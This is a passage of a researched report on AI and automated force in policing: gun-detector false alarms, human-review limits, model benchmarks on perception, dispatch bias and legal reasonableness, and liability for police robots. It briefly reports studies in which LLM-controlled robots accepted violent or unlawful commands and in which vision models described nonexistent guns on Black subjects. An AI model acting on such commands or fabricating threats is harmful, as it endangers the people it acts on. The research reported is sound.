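The base-rate problem is severe in schools, where guns in students' hands are very rare. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is visibly armed, and the software flags 95% of armed people and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. Among 10 million people, it would flag 95 of the 100 who are visibly armed and about 1,000 who aren't, so only about 9% of its alerts would be right.

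For half the alerts to be right, the software would have to cut its false alarm rate more than tenfold, to about 1 in 105,000 unarmed people. Detecting more of the guns would barely help, because even if the software caught all 100, only 9% of its alerts would be right.

A human reviewer can improve the figure a great deal, depending on how carefully he looks:

| Who checks the alerts | Real guns passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that are right |
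|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A trusting reviewer, who passes every gun and half the false alarms | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| A careful reviewer, who passes 95% of the guns and 4% of the false alarms | 90 | 40 | 69% |

Even after the careful reviewer checks the alerts, almost a third of those that reach police are false, and five more guns have gone unreported. A second reviewer who looked at the same misleading picture would help less than the first, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

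Other information can matter more than a second look because it changes the base rate. If a student's report of a gun in the building raised the base rate to 1 in 100, about 99% of the same software's alerts would be right. At Kenwood, there is no sign of any report of a gun other than the software's alert.

### What audits have found

The Maryland inspector general's 2025 report has the best recent figures on an AI gun detector in use. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software first flagged. The company sent the district thousands of alerts between November 2023 and November 2025, and fewer than 1% required notifying police. If both figures cover the same alerts, then of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying police.

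The students' lawsuit concludes that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the report does not quite establish this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A toy gun on a school bench may warrant an alert, though not a police response. The 99% figure still fairly describes how seldom an alert justified sending officers. It also makes the 90% score at Kenwood hard to interpret as a probability, unless most of the other alerts had much lower scores.

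The inspector general's figures do not show how many guns the cameras missed. In January 2025 a student shot and killed sixteen-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's software was running but sent no alert before the shooting began. The company has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. A student who survived sued in May 2026, alleging that the company had not properly disclosed such limits. Software cannot recognize a gun hidden in a waistband or a bag, so its hit rate for all guns in a school must be lower than its hit rate for guns visible to a camera.

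Detectors have also found real guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that one district's system identified six firearms. Whether that is a good result depends on how many guns came into those schools and how many false alerts staff handled. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, an entry on Kenwood, mentions another reported false Omnilert alert at Parkville High, after which staff moved students. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off a different company's system, which the school was helping to train, because it kept flagging everyday items as guns.

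Police have much longer experience with alerts about gunfire. ShotSpotter's microphones pick up a loud bang, software estimates where it came from and whether it was a gunshot, and a company reviewer decides whether to notify police. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021 that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Among the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%. Chicago stopped using the system in 2024.

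New York City's comptroller reported similar results in 2024. Of 940 alerts that police answered in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and judged 47 (5%) unfounded. They could not confirm the other 771.

The 9% and 13% are better read as the lowest plausible accuracy of the alerts. The true figures could be much higher, because someone can fire into the air and leave, and a revolver does not eject its casings. The audits do show that officers usually find nothing when they arrive. This matters to people nearby, whom officers may stop. In Chicago, police recorded an investigatory stop under the same event number as 2.1% of the alerts, and some officers cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down someone there.

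### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Human confirmation is the main safeguard in these systems, but research on automation gives reason to doubt its reliability. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

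Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This is discouraging for Baltimore County, whose main remedy was more training. The retraining may still help make sure principals know whom to call.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop taking alerts seriously. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had been right. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of chip bags and no guns would have reason to dismiss the next image quickly.

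People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the careful reviewer in the table missed 30% of the guns, he would forward only about two-thirds of the 95 that the software had caught.

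None of these experiments used armed police or images from gun detectors, so they do not predict how often reviewers at Omnilert or a school district will be wrong. At Kenwood, the company's reviewers accepted the false alert, and the district's rejected it a minute or two later. They may have reached different decisions because they had different jobs. Omnilert's staff were passing an image to someone else for a decision, and they risked much more by withholding an image of a real gun than by forwarding one of a bag. The district's staff had to decide whether armed officers should come to a school.

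In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A district could apply this by recording who confirmed each alert and reviewing mistakes with them. It could also mix in test images, as airport security does with pictures of weapons in baggage scans. Using images of phones, chip bags and real guns, the district could measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm a gun and how often they miss one.

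Review also delays the response. The district's check took a minute or two, which is a very long time if a student has started shooting. One answer is to send officers at once and call them off if a reviewer finds no gun. That would save time in a real attack, but it works only if the cancellation reaches the officers, and at Kenwood it did not.

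## Tests of AI models on perception and judgment relevant to force

A gun detector only has to recognize an object. A machine that took over more of a force decision would also have to follow what a person is doing, judge what he intends and give the same answer to the same facts. A robot would also have to control its body. Researchers have tested AI models on all of these abilities, mostly with tasks that have little to do with policing. Most of the tests use large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and answer questions in words. Newer ones can also process pictures, sound and video, and write code that controls a robot.

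### Seeing what is there

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 leading models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

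The researchers built each group around a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in an earlier trial, so the models would probably do better on ordinary pictures. But an officer has to interpret a moving hand on the first try, often in bad light.

Two programs that each score 97% on a single try can fail in different ways. Program A might misread the same 3% of scenes every time, while program B has a 3% chance of misreading any scene. If each program processes every scene four times, A is right all four times on 97% of scenes and B on about 89% (0.97⁴). B is easier to fix, because taking the majority of three readings would cut its error rate to about 0.3% and leave A's unchanged. The five best models solved every group of questions when they had four tries and needed only one success, so they behave partly like B. Majority voting works this well only if the errors are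 independent, however, and consecutive video frames of the same hand in the same shadow tend to produce the same error.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 short questions in seven categories, from reading text to tracking objects. The questions were designed to be easy for people, but the models tested still showed consistent weaknesses.

Models can also report objects that are not there. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) tested four models on matched images that differed only in the person's race and gender. Overall, the models were no more likely to read a scene as criminal when the person was Black. But one model described a nonexistent gun in images of Black subjects, including one of a person in a ski mask. Another described only the White man in the ski mask as a criminal. An average over all the images would have hidden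 both errors.

### Following events on police video

Tests on body-camera footage come closer to police work. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran four systems on 27 recordings, totaling 118 minutes, from 16 British police forces. Each system had to transcribe who said what and list when any of 16 types of event, such as handcuffing and Taser use, occurred.

Of the events reported by the best system, which the researchers had built themselves, 13.6% did not appear in the footage, compared with 29.5% for the worst system. The systems assigned between 27.7% and 47.6% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example by attributing an officer's words to a member of the public. Such errors could badly distort a judgment of intent, because the meaning of a threat depends on who made it. All four systems did worst on the three recordings that were mostly shouting or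 crowd noise, conditions in which police often use force.

The 13.6% is not an estimate for routine police video, because most of the recordings came from news outlets, which tend to publish severe incidents. Each system ran only once, and some of the models may have seen the footage during training, which would make them look better than they are. The test left out the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

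The systems needed 24 to 39 seconds to process a minute of footage, which is fast enough for reviewing recordings, but the officer outside the store has about a second. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with police in Rochester, New York, that examines footage in 30-second windows for training and review. The model has to look at a window again before citing it in an answer, a sensible precaution that takes time an officer facing a weapon doesn't have.

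Mustafa and Husain also tested software that matches a photograph of a knife to a catalog of 543 kinds. On a scale where 100 means that every correct match ranks above every wrong one, it scored 85.7 on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 on hard ones, with odd angles, clutter or a partly hidden blade. Many of the hard photographs came from real investigations. British police forces have used the software, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field.

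### Deciding whether to call the police

Describing a scene correctly does not settle how to respond to it. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested three leading models of the time on 928 home-security videos that people had posted to Neighbors, an app from Amazon's camera company Ring. Human annotators saw a crime, either a theft or a break-in, in 39% of the videos. The researchers asked each model, three times per video, whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

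| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12.3% |
| Recommended police, all videos | 20% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Recommended police, videos with no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| Gave different answers about police on repeat tries | 0.8% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 refused to answer about four times in five when asked whether someone should call the police, and the percentages reported for it exclude those refusals. In one video, a person stood near a door looking at some papers, and annotators recorded the person as a visitor waiting for the resident. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, but when asked about the police, it answered that someone should call them because the person might be stealing mail.

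Answers varied far more between models than within the same model. Depending on the pair, two models gave different kinds of answers on 30% to 77% of the videos. Darker skin did not make any model more likely to recommend calling the police. But GPT-4 and Gemini recommended it less often in neighborhoods with more white residents, after adjusting for the activity and other factors, even though they were not given the videos' locations. Jain and colleagues did not ask a group of residents the same questions, so their results do not show whether people would have been more consistent.

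Those models are long out of date. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on transcripts of invented emergency calls. The models rated each call on a five-level urgency scale adapted from one that American dispatchers use. Every call had two versions that differed in one detail: a Muslim name or style of dress, the gender of someone involved, or a description of the suspect as a Black man. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 in Mandarin.

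In the six calls about violence in progress, the detail moved the ranking by an average of only 0.015 of a level. In the nine more ambiguous calls, such as one about an abandoned bag, it moved the ranking by an average of 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from the ambiguous calls.

Only some of the shifts were toward greater suspicion. On average, signs that a man was Muslim led the models to rate the abandoned bag as more urgent, but a man loitering near a monument as less urgent. When a caller who had been followed home described the follower as Black, the models on average ranked the English version of the call lower, which could harm the caller, who might wait longer for help.

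Agreement among models also doesn't prove that they are right. Guey and colleagues designed one of the violent calls, an office hostage situation with confirmed casualties, to belong at the top level, but they report that every model placed the violent calls one level lower. If both statements are correct, all the models made the same mistake on that call.

Human dispatchers also find ambiguous calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 real calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of in-progress incidents and 83% of the others. Newer models may do well on clear cases but be least reliable on the ambiguous ones, where an officer would most need help.

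### Judging what is reasonable

American courts judge police force by what a reasonable officer would have done. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) tested whether models share human ideas of reasonableness by comparing 26 models with 500 people on legal scenarios. The models' answers differed measurably from people's but mostly fell within the human range. They favored the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The defendant in a suit over police force is usually an officer or a city, so a model with this leaning might favor the police.

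*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models followed ordinary people's intuitions more closely than they followed legal doctrine. It argues that this could help a judge who wants to know how an ordinary person would perceive a police encounter. Matching ordinary intuitions is less helpful for deciding on force, because ordinary people may care about things that the legal test leaves out, such as an officer's malice. The study also found that models were poor at assigning exact numbers, which a system designed to act only above a set probability of danger would need.

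*Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) asked models to describe what an officer should do in given situations, much as officers mentally rehearse before a shift. The researchers drew reference answers from 1,602 Korean National Police Agency manuals, and police experts helped grade the responses. The test measures whether a model can describe the right procedure, but knowing the procedure may not prevent mistaken shootings. Many officers in Taylor's simulator shot a man holding a phone, though they presumably knew the rules on deadly force.

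### Refusing an order and moving a body

A machine that applies force on command also has to recognize orders it should not carry out. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several highly rated models as robot controllers. All of them accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. The models also labeled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as able-bodied. Hundt and others had earlier shown that a robot program would act on commands that referred to a "criminal", although nobody can identify a criminal from a picture of a face.

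Refusing every forceful instruction would not solve the problem for police. The Sacramento deputies used a drone to take a knife from a man's hand, and a robot taking away his crutch would make nearly the same movement, so a model has to understand the situation to tell the two orders apart. Recent robot tests do not measure this, because they score whether a robot finishes a harmless task and include no instructions it should refuse.

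Those tests do show rapid gains in control. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a separate program trained to control movement. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) described a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice rounds per task, kept its notes and code, and then tried ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

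GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes included all 40 attempts on four tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a moving cart and walking to a goal without disturbing a package. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts on the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

Real robots show a similar pattern. The robotics company XDOF had models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, 30 times each. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Robot-control models generally do well at simple grasping and much worse with tools, soft objects and complicated contact. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks and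 reports that the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. It adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

None of these tasks involved a person. Holding someone's arm while he pulls away, without injuring him, involves soft objects and complicated contact, which robots handle worst. Firing a weapon takes far less dexterity. For now, milder force is therefore harder to automate than deadlier force, and a police department would find it technically easier to have a robot fire a gun or a Taser than restrain someone with its hands.

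### How to compare a machine with officers

No published study appears to have tested software and police officers on the same shoot-or-don't-shoot task. Claims that software would do better or worse than officers therefore rest on comparisons between different tests.

The Milwaukee simulator experiment would be a good starting point because researchers already know how officers responded to its filmed scenes. Researchers could show a model the same films, with the same viewpoint and sound, and require it to decide while the scene was running. They should also film new scenes and keep them private, so that no model could have been trained on them.

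Some scenes should be ambiguous about the object and others about intent. If every armed person in the test were dangerous, a program that fired at everyone with a gun would get a perfect score, so the test should include people who carry a gun lawfully or are putting one down. Researchers could also use Kelly and colleagues' method of writing variants around a known failure. They could start with the Doritos bag from Kenwood High School, then film the same boy in the same light holding a phone, holding a real pistol and holding nothing. Most people in the test should be unarmed, as most people on the street are.

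The test also has to include false prior information, because it misled so many officers in Taylor's experiment. Some runs should begin with a false report of a gun, some with an accurate report and some with no report. This is easier to test with a program than with officers, because researchers can show the same scene under each condition to a fresh copy that retains nothing from earlier runs. Officers would remember the scene, so each should see it only once, under a randomly chosen condition.

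Repeated trials would show whether a program makes the same mistake every time, like Program A, or makes mistakes at random, like Program B. Guey and colleagues ran each item 30 times, which is a reasonable model. A test also needs many scenes, however often each is repeated. In Milwaukee, decisions to shoot varied more between situations than between officers, so a program's results on eight situations are weak evidence of how it would handle a ninth.

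Scoring has to count both mistaken shootings and failures to shoot people who are about to fire. Suppose officers shoot 10% of unarmed people and fail to shoot 10% of attackers, while a machine shoots only 4% of unarmed people but fails to shoot 25% of attackers. The machine may just be more reluctant to fire. Researchers could lower its threshold for firing until it also fails to shoot 10% of attackers, and then compare mistaken shootings. If the machine now shoots 14% of unarmed people, it is worse than the officers.

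A third group of officers should take the test with the machine's advice, because police are more likely to adopt a system that alerts officers than one that fires. This group could do worse than officers working alone, as people with a computer aid did in the 1999 flight experiment.

### Why a good average does not settle rare cases

Suppose a system handles 10,000 encounters. It judges 99.9% of the 9,900 routine ones correctly, but only half of the 100 unusual ones, such as a child with a toy gun. Its overall accuracy is 99.4%, but it has made 50 mistakes in the encounters where a mistake is most likely to kill someone who posed no threat.

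Researchers can find such a weakness only by testing the unusual cases separately, and that takes many trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that it mistakenly shoots fewer than one child in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 different scenes with children and no mistakes. Showing the same scene 3,000 times would not count, because the trials would not be independent.

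Researchers also have to think of an unusual case before they can film it. A child with an airsoft pistol is now an obvious scene to include because police killed Tamir Rice, who had one. Departments could find some cases earlier by collecting false alerts and near misses, if these were recorded.

Officers also make rare mistakes, and nobody has tested each officer on 3,000 scenes. But officers differ from one another, so one may recognize a phone that another took for a gun. Copies of the same program are much more likely to be wrong together. In the home-video tests, a model's repeated answers about the police differed on at most 10% of videos, while different models disagreed on at least 30%. A department would therefore learn more from consulting a different model than from running the same one again, and it could treat disagreement as a reason to wait.

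## Whether an automated system could meet the legal and ethical standards

A police robot that carries a Taser could take the place of the officer outside the convenience store. An operator might control the robot remotely, approve or refuse the force its software proposes, or let the software decide on its own.

On paper, the constitutional test is generally the same whether an officer uses a robot, a gun or a fist, as the ACLU pointed out after the Dallas killing. The exceptions are weapons that cause shocking pain and weapons so unreliable that they are likely to hurt other people. It might therefore be unlawful for police to use a robot that often hit bystanders, even against someone they had good reason to stop.

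### The legal checklist, item by item

| Requirement | Remote control | Human confirmation | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a threat | Operator, through a camera | Software, then an operator who has seen its label | Software |
| Judge intent and resistance | Operator, with a narrower view | Operator, if he has time | No public test shows that software can do this reliably |
| Consider alternatives | Operator, often with more options than an officer on the spot | Software has already proposed force | Only the options its designers included |
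| Warn, with time to obey | Operator, by loudspeaker | Operator or a recording | A recording, and software must understand the reply |
| Reassess and stop | Operator, after any video delay | Operator, if each use needs fresh approval | Software, if it recognizes surrender |
| Get medical help | Officers nearby | Officers nearby | Software can call, but people must come |

The ACLU notes that a remote operator lacks the all-round awareness of someone at the scene, and that a poor signal can degrade what he does receive. But he can also bring a camera closer and look for longer. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in Chula Vista where police sent a drone to a report of a man waving a gun. The operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the responding officers. Officers who have heard that correction are much less likely to make the mistake produced by the false dispatch report in Taylor's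 study.

Asking a human to confirm the software's judgment can reinforce an error instead of catching it. An operator who sees a box marked "gun" before he has examined the object may be primed to see a gun, much like an officer who has been given a bad tip. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Policing Police Robots* that a human check may mean little if the operator cannot tell how the software reached its conclusion, which even the source code may not reveal. Designers could show the operator the plain video first, and the software's label only after he has recorded his own answer. This would make his judgment more independent but take a few seconds longer.

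Intent is the hardest item for software to judge alone. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that such a system could miss tone of voice and facial expression, and that officers read other people partly by relating to them as fellow humans. The organization thinks it unlikely that any machine will ever interpret people as well as a person does. The tests of AI models support a narrower conclusion, that current models do worst on ambiguous scenes. Nobody has tested them against officers on the same scenes, and the existing results don't show that models will never interpret people as well as officers do.

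Resistance is also hard to judge because people may not know how to behave around a robot. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another man and then stepped back. The court held that stepping back restored his right to self-defense, since people understand it as a sign of leaving a fight. Robots and people have no such shared signals. Human Rights Watch warns that someone might show fear or anxiety in front of a machine, which could then classify it as a threat.

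A person who shoves a robot away may be within their rights. Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot is property with no right to preserve itself, so someone who reasonably fears injury from one may be justified in destroying it. They were writing about ground robots in public places in general, and a court might treat a robot helping with a lawful arrest differently. But software that counted every shove as resistance would sometimes use force on people for protecting themselves.

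Giving a warning should be easier for a robot than for an officer. *Garner* requires a warning before deadly force only where feasible, and an officer facing a drawn gun may have no time to give one. A robot nearly always can, in several languages, because delay does not endanger an officer. Understanding the reply is harder to automate. If the man outside the store shouts "It's a phone!", a remote operator with a microphone can understand him, but the AI systems tested on British body-camera footage often confused who was speaking and did worst amid shouting.

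After a warning, the man may drop the phone and raise his hands. An operator's approval from two seconds earlier should lapse once he surrenders, because courts can judge each shot separately. An autonomous system would have to recognize the surrender on its own, even an imperfect one by someone who is drunk, injured or holding a child. If it shot him anyway, it could not treat his wounds. The UN principles require medical help for the injured, so police could not lawfully send an armed robot somewhere that medics could not quickly follow.

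### Who is the reasonable officer?

In Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, Joh observes that the law on police force "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats". Remote control makes this assumption harder to apply, but it still holds because the operator is the officer making the decision. A court can consider what he saw on his screen and what he had heard.

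If a person must confirm the system's decision to use force, the legal question is whether a reasonable officer would have trusted the software. If the software had a good record, trusting it might be reasonable even when it was wrong. The operator would then have acted lawfully, and the injured person might have nobody to sue. The officer who fired the fatal shots in the Houston raid received immunity on similar grounds.

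When an autonomous system uses force, there is no officer whose conduct the reasonable-officer test can judge. A court could instead ask what a reasonable human officer would have done with the same sensor data. The court would then keep the existing standard and treat as unreasonable the errors that no officer would make, such as firing because software reported a gun where there was no object at all.

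Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, supports that kind of comparison, arguing that researchers should study what kinds of mistakes an AI model makes as well as how many, and ask whether a person could understand the mistakes and limit the damage. By this measure, the Doritos alert at Kenwood High School was a fairly human mistake, since the company's reviewers made it too. Rane proposes reasonableness as a goal for developers and does not claim that current models meet it.

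A court could instead compare the machine with other machines. Isaacs and colleagues describe a proposal for self-driving cars under which liability depends on how safe a product is compared with similar products. For police robots, this standard could be very low. If every product on the market mistook one phone in ten for a gun, a product that did the same would pass. Rane similarly argues that the reasonable person is not the average person. The average driver sometimes texts at the wheel, which a reasonable driver does not do.

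Automation may also weaken the reason courts defer to police. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, argues that this deference presumes a specialized skill, which officers may lose as machines take over their work. An operator who approves boxes on a screen all day has a weaker claim to deference than an officer with 20 years on patrol.

### Split-second judgment when no officer is in danger

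The allowance in *Graham* for split-second judgments covers the officer's lack of time, uncertain information, and risk of being killed. A robot removes the danger to the officer but not necessarily the time pressure or the uncertainty.

To decide which rules should apply to robots, Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain police, such as the requirement to get a warrant, from rules that empower them, such as permission to pat down a suspect for weapons. A coercive search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot conducts it, so the constraints should generally apply to robots. But the law lets police frisk people mainly so that officers can protect themselves, and a robot does not need that protection. By the same reasoning, firing at a robot hardly justifies force in return, even though firing at officers may.

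Courts forgive some mistakes because frightened people are fallible. Joh similarly asks whether force should be reasonable in fewer circumstances for a machine that feels no fear. She is less sure that a robot should never be allowed to defend itself, because some people favor giving robots legal protection like that of animals. She suggests that a robot might use proportional nonlethal force to avoid destruction if a person authorizes it.

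The strictest position is easiest to defend when only the robot is at risk. If the man outside the store points a gun at the robot, the operator can back it away or let it be destroyed. If he points the gun at a clerk, someone has to decide immediately, so the allowance for hasty decisions still makes sense for a remote operator.

Leniency for split-second decisions makes less sense for an autonomous system. Its designers chose how certain it must be before firing, perhaps months earlier and with time to test the choice. They could fairly claim leniency if the image was blurred, but not on the grounds that they had only a second to decide.

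Robots could also narrow what counts as reasonable force by human officers. One of Justice Kavanaugh's worries in *Barnes* was that police may not find a driver who gets away. Guariglia, in Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*, says drones would be useful for following cars because they could prevent high-speed chases. An officer with a drone overhead could let the car go and keep it in view, so jumping onto the doorsill, as the officer did in *Barnes*, would be harder to defend.

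### How far back does *Barnes* reach?

The earlier events that courts must consider under *Barnes* plainly include an operator's decision to send in a robot, what he knew about it, and how he used it before firing. It is much less clear that they include an engineer's choice of alert threshold a year earlier, because the court still asks what a reasonable officer would have done with the facts the operator had.

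Known defects in the software would affect whether an operator's reliance on it was reasonable. Suppose a department has logged 40 alerts in which the software mistook an umbrella for a rifle. An operator who has read the log cannot reasonably treat the next rifle alert as certain. If nobody showed him the log, his ignorance may protect him from liability, and an injured person suing the city would have to show that its own policy or custom caused the harm.

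The U.S. Supreme Court has left open whether an officer's part in creating the danger counts against him. The question matters for robots because a machine rolling toward a confused man may provoke the movement that seems to justify force. California's 2019 law counts the officer's earlier conduct, and the European Court of Human Rights went further in *McCann* by judging how the authorities had planned the operation. That inquiry could readily extend to testing, thresholds and training, so European law is better equipped than American law to find fault with a badly designed system.

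### Who answers for the machine

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told a General Assembly committee in 2014 that officers' decreased personal involvement in force raises the question of "who is responsible if things go wrong" (Common Dreams, 2014). Human Rights Watch calls the result an accountability gap. It would be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine they could not understand, and there are legal obstacles to suing programmers.

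Isaacs and colleagues divide the responsibility according to what went wrong:

| What happened | Who should be liable |
|---|---|
| Police used a working robot to do something wrong | Police, and sometimes a vendor that failed to build in an obvious safeguard |
| Police gave the robot a proper task and it malfunctioned | Usually the vendor, unless police used it recklessly or for a task it was not designed for |
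| The robot did its task in an unforeseen and harmful way | Perhaps both |

Isaacs and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses an unforeseen method, stopping a bank robbery by blowing up the bank. For self-driving cars, more automation usually shifts liability from the driver to the manufacturer. For police robots, they would instead increase operators' liability as autonomy rises. They reason that self-driving cars locate objects better than people do, but there is no evidence that robots are better at judging whether someone is a threat, so police should have a strong reason to supervise them closely.

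Even under a clear rule, victims might not be compensated, because each new robot can create situations that no earlier case has addressed, allowing officers to claim qualified immunity. Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund modeled on the U.S. vaccine injury compensation program. Vendors and police departments would pay into it through a tax on each product, which would rise with past successful claims. Victims would claim against the fund, so they would not have to overcome immunity.

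The argument that automated force would create an accountability gap is weaker if it ignores how rarely officers are held accountable for using force now. Prosecutors seldom charge officers who kill someone. Still, an officer can be identified, can testify, and can lose his job. Replacing him with software would probably make accountability worse, because its maker, buyer and operator could all blame one another.

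### The strongest case for machines

The argument that machines could use force more justly than people comes mainly from military robotics, and its best-known advocate is the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Heyns (2017), who opposes autonomous weapons, describes the argument fairly in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. Soldiers make mistakes and commit atrocities out of fear, fatigue and revenge, and they often break the laws of war. Autonomous weapons could save civilians if they aimed better and lacked those emotions, so Arkin and others defend their use in some circumstances.

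Comparisons between policing and war are limited because the two have different purposes. Paul Scharre, who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, told NPR that the military uses robots in combat to kill the enemy, while police are there to protect citizens (Shapiro and Scott (2022), in *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force*). A machine that identified enemy soldiers perfectly would have no equivalent task in policing, because being a suspect does not make someone a lawful target.

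Advocates for policing mostly defend remote control, not autonomy. Isaacs and colleagues write that proponents think officers would use force more judiciously at a distance, citing the legal scholar Ric Simmons and an article about the Taser inventor's plan to put the weapon on drones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, warns about robots but also notes that officers who believe they are in danger can panic. It suggests this may have happened when an officer killed Philando Castile in 2016.

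The strongest case for an automated system starts with the danger officers face. An officer may shoot a man holding a phone because, if the phone had been a gun, the officer might have died while taking another second to look. A robot can take that second because nobody has to shoot to defend it. It also does not lose its temper, applies the same threshold to everyone, and records the whole encounter.

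The evidence partly supports the claim about fear. In the 2012 experiment, anxious officers shot surrendering suspects more often. But nobody in Taylor's simulator was in danger, and most officers who heard the false gun report still shot the man with the phone. A machine without fear could still make this kind of error if it received bad information.

The best argument that an automated system could meet the legal and ethical standards is that it can wait before using force. Many of the 29 threat-perception failures in Philadelphia might have become obvious within a few seconds. Officers would have had far less reason to shoot Charles Byers, who had a hatchet, if they had stayed behind cover while a robot faced him.

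But police do not always use the time a robot gives them, as the Sacramento deputies showed when they sent in a dog. A commentary on the academic blog Duck of Minerva makes a similar criticism of lethal robots. It is troubling if police keep choosing to kill, because a machine that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas or a flash device instead.

Chicago officers on comparable assignments used very different amounts of force, a problem that consistent rules would address. But a mistake in those rules would affect every decision made with them. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, distinguish "retail" from "wholesale" bias. In their example, a biased caseworker who handles 12 cases a day affects about 3,000 people a year. If 300 caseworkers all have to use software with the same bias, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, and nobody can avoid it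 by asking for a different caseworker.

The law also requires force to be reasonable, and a machine could not apply that requirement mechanically because it is a standard, not a rule. Rane contrasts a rule, such as a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, with a standard, such as not driving too fast in bad weather. A robot that fired whenever it was 95% sure that someone had a gun would be consistent but would break the law, because many people with guns threaten nobody.

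Whether a robot provides a full record depends on the department that uses it. A robot can save everything its sensors receive, but the NYPD does not keep its robots' video, and Dallas police did not release most of their footage for almost five years. Chengeta (2016), in *Can robcop serve and protect within the confines of law enforcement rules*, expects autonomous weapons to bring the same lack of transparency as armed drones.

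Remote control already provides most of these advantages. An operator in a van is not in physical danger, can wait, and can record the encounter. Autonomy adds consistency and speed, but speed matters least when the robot's main advantage is that it can wait. The strongest argument for using machines therefore mostly supports keeping officers out of danger and gives little support to letting software choose whom to hurt.

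### The case against

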